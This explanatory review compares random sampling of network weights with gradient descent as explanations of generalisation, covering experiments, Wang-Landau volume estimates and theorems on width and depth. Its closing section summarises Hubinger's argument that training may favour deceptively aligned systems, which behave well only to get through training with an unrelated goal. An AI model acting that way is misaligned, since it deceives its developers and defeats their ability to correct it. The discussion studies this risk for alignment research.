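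Peleg and Hein varied LeNet from 269 to 43,746 weights on the digits, and ran similar tests on a fully connected network and a small ResNet. On average, SGD improved with width in each case, while guessing stayed about level, apart from a slight gain for the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The share of random draws that fitted the data did not change with width either. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD's bias. But that bias could equally be said to depend on the architecture, because the same SGD rule found worse solutions in narrow networks. Those networks do have good solutions. The narrowest LeNet generalised well when it had 400 training examples, but SGD did not find such weights when it had only a few.

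Depth had a different effect. Guessing did worse in deeper networks, and SGD did worse or stayed level. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance, which suggests that their random functions are more complex. Because both methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They limit this conclusion to small training sets, because deep networks often generalise very well when data are plentiful. Both trends held when they repeated the test with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7.

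### Volumes measured by physicists

A rule that labels images at random fits n examples from two classes with probability 2^(−n). For 16 examples that is one draw in 65,536, and for 32 it is one in 4.3 billion. Random networks do better on easy tasks because they tend to compute simple functions, which is presumably how Peleg and Hein could fit 128 examples. Guessing is still far from practical for ten classes and several hundred examples.

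Physicists have methods for estimating how many arrangements of atoms have a certain energy, even when those arrangements are extremely rare. They call this number the density of states, and its logarithm the entropy. The same methods can estimate how much of weight space gives a certain training loss and test accuracy.

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied small fully connected networks that classified points from two interleaved spirals, using 40 training points. He used sampling to estimate the average test accuracy of all weight settings with a given training loss, and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained to the same loss by full-batch Adam. The sampled average was higher in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 12 percentage points. In the largest network after the longest training, Adam reached 78%, while the average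 for weights with the same loss was 87%. The test accuracy of sampled networks rose with depth and fell with width.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended this to four tasks with molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating the motion of atoms. They treated a network's weights as positions and its loss as energy, so the gradient of the loss becomes a force. The method still uses gradients, but to explore weight space and estimate volumes, and it corrects for the regions it visits too often. In general, the weights that fill most of the volume at a low training loss generalised better than those found by SGD and other conventional methods. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage.

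If they are right, gradient descent introduces a slightly harmful bias on these tasks. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a 2025 follow-up, suggests a mechanism. It studies grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. A liquid that cools too quickly turns into a disordered glass instead of a crystal. Similarly, the paper argues, gradient-based optimisers lower the loss so quickly that the weights get stuck at fits that do not generalise.

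Sampled and trained networks can also differ when both seem to have learned the task. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had learned modular arithmetic then memorised new, noisy data. Sampled high-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%.

Yang and colleagues found that sampling generalises better than gradient training, especially in narrow networks, whereas Peleg and Hein found that SGD generalises better and that its advantage grows with width. The two results partly agree on width, since both imply that widening a network favours gradient training over sampling. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified model, in which guessing generalises worse with more width and better with more depth.

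### The dataset-size explanation

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) propose that the amount of training data explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein's main experiments used at most 32 examples, whereas Pakman and colleagues place Yang and colleagues' in a "high sample regime". With few examples, networks that fit the training data perfectly vary widely in how well they generalise, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. Pakman and colleagues argue that as the number of examples grows, typical perfect fits approach the quality of trained networks.

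They tested this on ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Each weight could only be 1 or −1, so the smallest of their three networks, with 75,958 weights, had 2^75,958 possible settings. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, as Zhang had, to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that give A correct answers on the training set and Q on the test set.

The idea is to use a walk through weight space that visits rare and common test accuracies equally often. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 networks have a test accuracy of 70% and the other 100 have 80%. A walk that always moves to a randomly chosen network spends 90% of its time at 70%. Suppose instead that the walk accepts every move from 70% to 80%, but only one in nine of the moves back. The chance of moving up from a 70% network is 0.1, and the chance of moving down from an 80% network is 0.9 × 1/9, which is also 0.1. The walk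 therefore spends half its time in each group. The acceptance rate that makes the visits equal is the ratio of the group sizes, 100/900.

In practice nobody knows the group sizes beforehand, so the algorithm learns them as it goes:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
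4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly, replace f with its square root, reset the count of visits and continue.

The factor f starts at e, about 2.718, and the walk ends when f is so close to 1 that the estimates barely change. To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point band. They split this band among several parallel walks that occasionally exchanged networks.

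The number of networks with no training errors peaks at a certain test accuracy and falls steeply on either side. A randomly drawn network that fits the training data would therefore almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. The next table compares this accuracy with that of gradient training in the smallest network. The last column divides the error of random sampling by that of full-batch training.

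| Data and number of examples | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training | Gap to full batch (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
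| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

### Is sampling catching up?

The gap in percentage points narrows on both datasets, and Pakman and colleagues base their conclusion on this. But if two methods both improve towards 100%, the gap has to shrink eventually, even if one always makes twice as many mistakes as the other. The ratio of errors does not have this problem. It rises from 1.7 to 2.2 on the digits, so sampling falls further behind, but drops from 1.7 to 1.4 on the clothing. Between 30 and 600 examples, the ratio also rises on the digits and falls on the clothing for their two other networks, one with an extra layer and one with twice as many hidden units.

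The ratio also depends on the baseline. On the digits, it falls from 1.6 against full-batch training to 1.4 against mini-batch training, because mini-batch training improved less with more data. The evidence that sampling narrows the gap with gradient training is therefore reasonable for the clothing but weak for the digits. Sampling had not caught up on either dataset by 600 examples, and in all three networks it did worse with 600 examples than either kind of gradient training did with 300.

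Mini-batch noise cannot explain gradient descent's remaining advantage over random sampling, because full-batch training, which has no such noise, beat random sampling every time. Full-batch training was also more accurate than mini-batch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Both methods used Adam with the same learning rate, so better tuning might change which of them is more accurate.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak sharpens as the training set grows, so random fits become more alike in accuracy. They take this as a sign that the architecture has more influence over the result when there is more data. A sharper peak makes a random fit's accuracy easier to predict, but it does not bring that accuracy closer to a trained network's. If the trained network's accuracy lies well outside the peak, sharpening alone makes random fits that match it rarer. They become rarer overall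 only if the peak sharpens faster than the gap between the peak and the trained network's accuracy closes.

The restriction to binary weights could matter too. In the toy model y = abx, allowing only the weights 1 and −1 removed slope 0, the most common function. Real networks with binary weights likewise lose one source of the bias towards simple functions, because they cannot switch off a connection by giving it a weight near zero. The restriction also affects gradient descent, because a weight that can only be 1 or −1 cannot change by a small amount. Pakman and colleagues therefore used BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous value for each weight and uses its sign. A comparison with continuous weights could favour either random guessing or gradient descent more than theirs does.

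### Other explanations for the conflict

Dataset size does not explain all of the earlier results. Zhang found that sampling had a clear advantage with only 40 training points, barely more than the 32 Peleg and Hein used. For one of their tasks, Yang and colleagues used 250 images of digits, fewer than the 300 Pakman and colleagues used when they found that gradient descent did much better.

The number of examples relative to the size of the network may matter more. Yang and colleagues' digit network had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per training image, and Zhang's largest had 258, or about 6 per point. Peleg and Hein's full LeNet had more than 2,700 weights per example when it trained on 16 images. Pakman and colleagues' smallest network had about 2,500 per example with 30 images and still had 127 with 600. In these experiments, sampling did well where there were few weights per example. But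 Pakman and colleagues also tested a wider network with twice as many weights as their smallest. The gap between sampling and full-batch training changed by at most 2.4 points in each of six comparisons, so the ratio of weights to examples can't fully explain the results either.

The studies also defined a fit differently. Peleg and Hein accepted any network with no training errors, as did Pakman and colleagues. Zhang, like Yang and colleagues, compared networks at a given training loss. Zhang also kept every sampled weight within fixed limits, so a network could not reach a low loss just by having very large weights and had to classify the training points with a comfortable margin. Selecting random networks by loss therefore gives them some of the margin that gradient descent would otherwise add. Chiang and colleagues did much the same when they matched networks on normalised loss.

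This could explain why studies that match on loss find sampling at least as good as gradient training, while those that match only on training error find it worse. It also fits the near-tie that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 digits, because their infinite-width posterior for the squared loss required outputs close to fixed targets. It cannot be the only factor, because Zhang reports that typical networks with no training errors were also highly accurate. Researchers could separate the explanations by sampling the same network under both conditions with several amounts of data.

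Even a clear answer would leave generalisation partly unexplained, because whether a region of weight space counts as "good" depends on the labels of the test data. Changing the correct answers outside the training set could make good regions bad and bad regions good without changing their volumes. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which gives good solutions a large volume only when the true function is simple.

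### Why large models are out of reach

Random guessing is impractical for training networks because it takes too much computation. Random labels for 600 images in ten classes are all correct with probability 10^(−600), and even with a simplicity bias, the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the number of examples. Peleg and Hein therefore could not check whether depth helps guessing when data are plentiful.

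The Wang-Landau method doesn't rely on a lucky draw, but it is also slow. Each proposed change to a few weights means testing the network again on the entire training set and 10,000 test images. The wider network used by Pakman and colleagues had 151,862 weights, each with two possible values. With 600 digits, each walk needed almost 970 million such steps and took 645 hours, or nearly four weeks.

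Language models with billions of weights are far too large for this. They also rarely fit their training text perfectly, because the next word is often uncertain, so there is no set of perfect fits to sample from. Researchers would instead have to measure how much of weight space has a loss below some threshold, and the result could depend on the threshold. Yang and colleagues were able to include a small language-modelling task because their method estimates volume at each level of loss. No experiment has compared a large trained model with random weights that reach the same loss. Extrapolating from the small networks is risky because the trend differed between two sets of small grey images. As the number of examples rose from 30 to 600, sampling improved relative to full-batch training on one set and worsened on the other.

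## What has been proved about networks found by random sampling?

Theorists can prove what random sampling would give even for networks too large to sample, but their theorems rely on assumptions about the true function and the distribution of the weights. Some theorems show that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data also generalise. Another shows that such networks can be useless on a problem that gradient descent solves.

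### Why a random fit should generalise

A randomly drawn network has some probability p of computing the target, the function that produced the labels. The target always fits the training data, so Guess and Check stops no later than the first draw that matches the target, which takes 1/p draws on average. Guess and Check therefore picks its answer from a list of about 1/p functions drawn independently of the training data.

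Some functions on the list may be bad, but they are unlikely to fit by luck. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits N random examples with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The chance that at least one of 1/p such functions fits is therefore at most e^(−εN)/p. To keep this below δ, we need

N ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

Suppose p is 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. Then ln(1/p) is 27.7, and for 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is 3.0. With 1,000 examples, the error is at most 30.7/1,000, or about 3.1%. If p were a million times smaller, the bound would rise only to 4.5%. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so it matters only through its effect on p.

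This derivation treats the length of the list as fixed, although it is random. The first 1/p draws contain no match about 37% of the time. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues allow a longer list to deal with this in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). About 3/p draws are enough to include a match 95% of the time, and tripling the list adds only ln 3, or 1.1, to the numerator. Their full lemma replaces ln(1/δ) with 3 ln(2/δ), which raises the bound in the example from 3.1% to 3.9%. According to Pakman and colleagues, Berchenko made the same kind of argument in another 2024 paper.

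The simple formula can also be derived by comparing volumes, without counting draws. Each bad function fits the training set with probability at most e^(−εN), so the bad functions that fit fill at most e^(−εN) of weight space, on average over training sets. The target function fills a fraction p of weight space and always fits. Bad functions therefore make up, on average, at most e^(−εN)/p of the volume that fits. This is a version of the volume hypothesis that holds whenever p is large enough for the amount of data.

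Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for individual training sets. In the example with 1,000 training points, functions with an error of 10% or more fill less than about 0.001% of the volume that fits the data, except on about 0.001% of training sets. With 2,000 points, both fractions fall below one in a trillion. An optimiser that generalises badly on such a task must pick these functions far more often than random sampling does. The theorem covers only random draws, so it does not rule this out.

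### Narrow targets and redundant weights

These guarantees are useful only if p is not too small. A large network can compute a vast number of functions, so p would be far too small if they were all equally likely. Buzaglo and colleagues use computer programs to explain how redundancy prevents this. Suppose each program is a string of 100 random bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that needs only 10 bits, including the marker, has probability at least 2^(−10), because the other 90 bits can take any value. The same would be true if the strings were a million bits long. If each valid program were instead listed only once, without unused bits, short programs would lose their advantage.

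In a network, the unused bits correspond to the weights of units that don't affect the output. Take the earlier model y = (ab + cd)x, with each weight equal to −1, 0 or 1, and let the target have slope 1. The narrower model y = abx computes the target with a = b = 1. The wider model does too if a = b = 1 and c = 0, whatever the value of d, so at least 3 of its 81 settings match the target (the full count is 20). An extra pair of weights multiplies the number of settings by nine but lowers the guaranteed share of matching settings only by a factor of three, here from 1/9 to 1/27.

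Buzaglo and colleagues extend this count to deep networks. Each weight takes one of Q values, including 0, with equal probability, and the activation function must output 0 when its input is 0. They assume that a narrow network, which they call the teacher, labels every input correctly. It has the same depth as the random network but fewer units per layer. If layer l has d*_l units in the teacher and d_l in the random network, then

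ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q · Σ d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1).

The sum counts the weights that must take a particular value. In each layer, d*_l units copy the teacher. Their bias terms and their weights from other copies must match the teacher's, and their weights from surplus units must be 0. The weights into surplus units can take any value.

The bound improves if every unit also has its own scale factor, as in some forms of normalisation. Setting a surplus unit's scale and bias to 0 switches it off, so all the weights into and out of it can take any value. The sum then becomes Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l).

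For example, take a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, whose weights take 16 possible values. Suppose that a teacher with two hidden layers of 10 units produces the labels. The table shows how many examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence.

| Learner | Weights that count | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any wide network that fits | 1,103,001 | 30.6 million |
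| Random wide network that fits | 12,021 | 333,000 |
| The same with scale factors | 5,112 | 142,000 |
| Any network of the teacher's size that fits | 1,131 | 31,000 |

The first and last rows use the classical bound, which counts every function the network could compute. Random sampling needs about 90 times fewer examples than this bound requires for the wide network, even though the sampling doesn't use the fact that the target is narrow.

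The theorem needs a finite set of weight values because a weight drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never exactly 0 or exactly equal to the teacher's. The probability of copying the teacher would then be zero, and the bound would be infinite. Increasing precision from 4 bits per weight (16 values) to 32 bits multiplies the number of examples needed by about eight. For continuous weights in two-layer networks, Buzaglo and colleagues instead assume that the training examples are separated from the teacher's boundaries by a certain angle, so a slightly different network gives the same labels. On Gaussian inputs this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, and the resulting bound was no better.

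The main uncertainty is whether a suitable teacher exists for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound could explain a 30% error on ImageNet for ResNet-18 only if the teacher had at most an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 weights in total. The teacher would also have to label every image correctly, and they acknowledge that no network has achieved zero test error even on handwritten digits. Their version for imperfect teachers needs a number of examples that grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

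A narrow teacher also restricts how the target can depend on the inputs. In the table's example, the teacher's first layer has 10 units, so the labels can depend on only 10 combinations of the 100 inputs. This is less restrictive for convolutional networks, where channels take the place of units, because a colour image has only three input channels.

### A bound based on the training labels

Nobody can calculate p without knowing the target. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use P(S) instead, the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood. Their bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the average error of a random classifier according to how far its distribution has moved from a prior chosen before seeing the data.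 For m training examples and confidence 1 − δ, it is

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

where ε is the average error of functions drawn from the Bayesian posterior P_B. The target is one of the functions that fit, so P(S) is at least p and usually larger. In return, the bound covers only the average. An average error of 2% could still mean that one draw in twenty has an error of 40%, whereas Buzaglo and colleagues' lemma directly limits the chance of such a draw.

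If the prior made every two-class labelling of the m training examples equally likely, P(S) would be 2^(−m) and the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing. The bound falls when the prior gives the true labels a higher probability. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated P(S) for 10,000 images, with ten classes merged into two, and compared the bounds with the test errors of trained networks.

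| Data | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Digits | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Clothing | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Clothing | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

In the first row, the bound corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^(−620), compared with 10^(−3010) for coin flips, and is nearly six times the actual error. The bound is almost uninformative for CIFAR-10, but it ranks the three datasets correctly. It also rises with the test error as more of the training labels are random. The numbers are estimates, not strict guarantees, because they rely on the infinite-width NNGP and expectation propagation.

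The theorem covers networks drawn from P_B, while the errors in the table come from trained networks. To apply it to training, we have to replace ln(1/P(S)) with KL(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution of functions that training finds. This divergence is the average of ln[Q(f)/P(f)] over functions f drawn from Q. If every function in Q fits the data, it splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(S)) + KL(Q‖P_B).

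For Bayesian sampling, Q is P_B and the second part is zero. For SGD, the second part measures how far P_SGD is from P_B, and its size is unknown for realistic networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis therefore had to assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. They tested this on the seven-bit network with Adam and another variant of SGD, and found close agreement with some scatter. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on that task.

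A moderate difference between SGD and the posterior would have little effect on the bound. If SGD found no function more than 1,000 times as often as the posterior does, the second part would be at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, while ln(1/P(S)) is about 1,430 for the convolutional network on digits. But Mingard and colleagues' results with partly random labels suggest that the difference may be much larger on other tasks.

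### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues compare Guess and Check with gradient descent on low-rank matrix sensing. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and it has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, ?). Any number could be the missing entry, but the matrix has rank one only if it is 4, which makes the second row twice the first.

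In general, the learner receives n measurements of an unknown matrix W*, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit the data. The test uses other weighted sums, whose weights are orthogonal to those used in training, so the training measurements alone do not determine the test sums. A learner can predict these sums only if it is biased towards the right kind of matrix.

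The model is a product of d weight matrices,

W = W_d ⋯ W_2 W_1,

sometimes with an activation function between the factors. This is a fully connected network in another form, because column j of W is the network's output for an input with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The width k is the number of hidden units in each layer. Alexander and colleagues keep it large enough for W to have any rank, so a preference for low rank cannot come from a limit on what the model can represent. Guess and Check accepts a draw if its mean squared error on the measurements is below a chosen threshold.

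### Why guessing fails in wide models

Alexander and colleagues prove that widening the model eventually makes the data useless to Guess and Check. As the width k grows with the measurements, depth and threshold fixed, the probability that an accepted draw generalises approaches the probability for a single random draw made without looking at the data. With Gaussian weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The weights must be independent, with a symmetric distribution and the usual scaling for width. The activation function must be antisymmetric, so that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. The identity function and tanh qualify, but ReLU doesn't.

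The proof is easiest to follow for two factors with no activation function. Each entry of W is then a sum of k independent products of two weights. By the central limit theorem, the scaled sum approaches a Gaussian distribution as k grows. Two entries in the same row share the weights from W_2, but these are multiplied by different weights from W_1, whose signs are independent. The entries are therefore uncorrelated, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. In a very wide model, the three known numbers in the 2 × 2 example would give no information about the fourth. The same holds for weighted sums of the entries whose coefficient vectors are at right angles to each other.

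At finite width k, the sizes of the entries are still somewhat dependent. With Gaussian weights, the correlation between the squares of two entries in the same row is 1/(k + 3), which is 0.2 at width 2 and about 0.01 at width 100.

For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues use a 2023 theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie, which covers two factors with no activation function, very small random starting weights and small steps. The measurements must also satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that for every matrix of low rank, the sum of its squared measurements must be close to the sum of its squared entries. A large enough set of random measurements usually satisfies this. Gradient descent then gets close to W*, and its probability of failure falls exponentially with width. As with squared weights that start near zero, the strongest components grow first, which favours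 a solution with few components.

Gradient descent therefore succeeds on a problem where Guess and Check, applied to the same wide model and the same measurements, does no better than chance. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof of such a case. The proof shows that gradient descent is needed only in comparison with Guess and Check, since an algorithm that searched directly for the lowest-rank matrix could also find W*.

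Gradient descent's success here depends on the small starting weights as well as the optimiser. If it started from weights as large as those that Guess and Check draws, an extremely wide model would be in the kernel regime. Training would then correct the measured sums and leave the others at their random starting values, as in the linear example with a Gaussian start.

The theorem also fixes the training threshold before the width grows, so a threshold that tightens as the width grows might still let Guess and Check generalise. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only for a special case with a square matrix, two factors, no activation function, Gaussian weights and an all-zero target.

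### Why guessing succeeds in deep models

Increasing depth has the opposite effect. Here Alexander and colleagues assume that W* has rank one and norm one (its squared entries sum to one), that the network has no activation function, and that the measurements have the restricted isometry property. They draw Gaussian weights and rescale each draw so that W also has norm one. They prove that an accepted draw's test error is below a constant multiple of the training threshold, except with a probability that falls like 1/d.

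This happens because a product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. If each layer stretched the strongest direction 1.5 times as much as the next strongest, the ratio between them after 20 layers would be more than 3,000. The first and last matrices can prevent this if they nearly cancel the dominant direction. The proof shows that the probability of this is at most a constant divided by d.

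If W is close to rank one, its difference from W* is close to a matrix of rank two or less. By the restricted isometry property, such a difference cannot be large if all its measurements are small, so a draw that fits must be close to W*. The last step is to show that draws that fit do not become too rare. Since the weights are Gaussian, W is equally likely to be near any rank-one matrix of norm one, and the chance that it is near W* does not vanish as depth grows.

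Buzaglo and colleagues saw a similar effect of depth in a different model, the diagonal linear network, where each coefficient is a product of separate weights. The true function used only one input. Random sampling generalised barely better at depth two or three than at depth one, but clearly better in much deeper models. Gradient descent from small initial weights already favours sparse solutions at depth two, so in shallow models it adds a bias that random sampling lacks.

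### The experiments

Alexander and colleagues checked both theorems with a 5 × 5 target of rank one and 15 measurements. For the width experiments they used two factors and 100 million draws per trial. As the width grew, Guess and Check got worse until it did no better than a random matrix. It also got worse with width when they used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero, although the theorem does not cover that activation function. Gradient descent generalised well at every width with tanh or no activation function, but less well with leaky ReLU. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that random draws almost never fitted the measurements.

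The width experiments accepted randomly drawn networks that fit the measurements only loosely. A network's mean squared error on the measurements had to be below 0.02, while predicting zero for every measurement would give about 0.04. A stricter threshold might have given Guess and Check more useful information at small and moderate widths.

The experiments on depth used a threshold of 0.0035 and a billion draws per trial. Guess and Check improved as depth increased from 2 to 10, and its performance approached that of gradient descent. The same trends appeared when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution, and when each measurement revealed a single entry of the target matrix. With a rank-two target and 22 measurements, gradient descent did worse at larger depths because its bias towards low rank became too strong, and it found matrices with a lower effective rank than the target.

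### How the theorems fit together

The width theorem is compatible with Buzaglo and colleagues' result that wide random networks generalise when the teacher is narrow, because their guarantee requires more data as the network widens. For a two-layer network with five inputs, one output, no bias terms and weights of −1, 0 or 1, and a teacher with one hidden unit, the bound requires 221 examples for an error below 10% at width 5, and about 11,000 at width 1,000. The width theorem also involves a narrow teacher, since a rank-one matrix is a linear network with one hidden unit, and guessing fails to recover it. But Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed while the width grows without limit, so Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee soon stops applying.

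The two theorems also use different priors, but discrete weights alone do not remove the conflict, because the width theorem also covers weights drawn uniformly from −1, 0 and 1.

The 1/p argument helps to explain why width and depth have opposite effects. In a very wide model, all 25 entries of a 5 × 5 matrix are independent, so a random draw has to get 25 numbers right, and 15 measurements are too few to determine them all. A very deep model with norm one almost always gives a matrix close to rank one. A rank-one matrix of norm one has only eight free numbers, which 15 measurements can be enough to determine. The deep model has this advantage only if the target also has rank one, because a prior concentrated on rank-one matrices would make a target of higher rank very unlikely.

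The choice of activation function also matters. In an infinitely wide network with one ReLU layer and no bias terms, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, instead of zero. Knowing one output therefore gives some information about the other, which may help or mislead depending on the target. This may be one reason the accuracy of guessing stayed about level as Peleg and Hein widened their networks, instead of falling to chance. Their deeper networks did worse under guessing, contrary to the depth theorem, but those networks were nonlinear and classified images, and the theorem does not imply that depth favours the right functions in that setting.

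## What does the answer change for predicting how trained AI systems behave?

The experiments and theorems so far concern whether a network gives the right answers on new inputs of the kind it saw in training. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, also want to know what a system will do in situations that never came up in training. Good behaviour in training doesn't determine what the system will do in those situations, so the answer depends on inductive bias.

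If training nearly samples from a fixed prior over functions, researchers could predict a system's behaviour by finding which functions that fit the training data are most probable under that prior. If the path training takes through weight space matters, they would have to study what the network learns first and how that limits what it learns later. This is why alignment researchers were interested in Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD reaches functions roughly as often as random sampling would. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a summary written for alignment researchers, values the work for helping to explain why networks work at all, whereas most research only improves performance on some dataset. It also warns that the tasks were small and that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

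### Path dependence

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as how sensitive a trained network's behaviour is to the details of the training process and its dynamics. When path dependence is high, a small change in the training procedure can greatly change how the final network generalises. Circuits (groups of weights that together do one part of the task) that form early survive to the end of training, and can prevent other circuits from forming by already performing the same function. When path dependence is low, similar training runs produce similar networks regardless of what the networks learn first, and better circuits often replace the early ones.

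| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks halfway through training | Probably still valid at the end | Later changes may invalidate them |
| Early interventions | Can shape the final network | Mostly wear off |
| Two laboratories with slightly different procedures | May get different behaviour | Get similar behaviour |
| Designing training to follow a chosen prior | Almost impossible | Perhaps possible |

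Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which column is right, and offer possible mechanisms rather than experiments. On one side, an early feature can remove the gradient that a rival needs to develop, and some features have several parts that are useless on their own. On the other, grokking can wipe out early circuits, and a high-dimensional space may contain plenty of low-loss paths between solutions that look very different. They also note that a prior would be easier to design if SGD were approximately a Bayesian sampler, but say in a footnote that they mostly disbelieve the conclusions people draw from work on that idea.

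Readers of the post offered evidence both for and against path dependence. Induction heads, circuits that help language models continue repeated patterns, appear at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures, which counts against it. But in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, runs that differ only in their random seed often end quite differently. Path dependence probably varies between training procedures, so there may be no general answer.

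Training can also depend on the optimiser without being path-dependent. In linear classification, gradient descent and sign descent each maximise a different kind of margin, whatever the starting point, so they learn different classifiers. Evidence that training is insensitive to its early stages would therefore not show that the architecture sets the bias.

Variation between runs also doesn't prove that the path matters. In the nine-setting model y = abx, one training example left slope 0 with posterior probability 5/7 and slope −1 with 2/7. Two independent draws from this posterior always agree on the training example, but they disagree about x = −1 with probability 2 × 5/7 × 2/7, or about 41%. Guess and Check follows no path, so the disagreement comes entirely from the posterior, which gives probability to both slopes.

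The best-known example of variation between runs is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy and colleagues, 2020). According to Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the study fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data, and the copies performed alike on some tests and completely differently on others. Hubinger infers that something in the training dynamics must have been highly path dependent. That may be so, but random draws from a broad posterior could differ in the same way. The copies also shared an optimiser and differed by chance, so the result doesn't show that another optimiser would have favoured different behaviour. It does show that models can score equally well on familiar inputs and still behave differently on others.

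A more direct test would train one network on the same task by two routes. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference paper, does this for three small problems: classifying phases of a model of magnetism, modular addition and recognising handwritten digits. For each, it induces both grokking and steady learning, in which training and test loss improve together, then compares the networks' internals. The two routes led to the same features but encoded them differently, which is mixed evidence for path dependence.

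### Two routes to the same prediction

Hubinger's talk applies the distinction to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because looking aligned serves some other goal. During training, such a system would behave the same as one that shares its developers' goals. Hubinger therefore treats which of the two training produces as a question of inductive bias, and argues the case separately for high and low path dependence.

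He assumes that training is varied enough that only systems with a full understanding of the intended objective do well, and he compares three kinds of system. An internally aligned system has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned system has a goal that points to the intended one, of the form "whatever those people want", and works out the rest from its knowledge of the world. A deceptively aligned system has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well to get through training unchanged.

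To predict the outcome under high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many steps lead to each kind of system and how much each step improves performance. Early in training, a system has only proxies, which are goals that happen to correlate with the intended one. For example, a network trained on a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge may learn to go right rather than to get the coin. To become internally aligned, a system would have to perfect its proxies before it learned that it was being trained. Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because improving a proxy has diminishing returns and learning about the world usually improves performance more.

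For corrigible alignment, training has to replace the proxies with a pointer, and many pointers are only nearly right. A duckling's simple pointer to its mother is the first thing it sees, which fails if that is a person. Correcting such errors takes many steps. Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment needs only one simple change, which is to extend the proxy from coins in this game to coins for all time. A system that understands training then has a reason to do whatever the training rewards, so its performance improves at once. After that, training no longer creates pressure to correct the goal.

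Under low path dependence, the path training takes has little effect on the result, so Hubinger compares finished systems by simplicity and speed. He supposes that internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive systems each consist of a model of the world, a procedure for finding good plans and a goal. He takes the first two parts to be about equally complex in all three kinds of system, so they differ in simplicity mainly because of their goals. Internal alignment requires a full description of the intended objective, and corrigible alignment requires a correct pointer to it, whereas deception works with almost any long-term goal, including one that is very short to describe. Deceptive systems are slower, though, because they have to reason from their own goal to the behaviour that training rewards.

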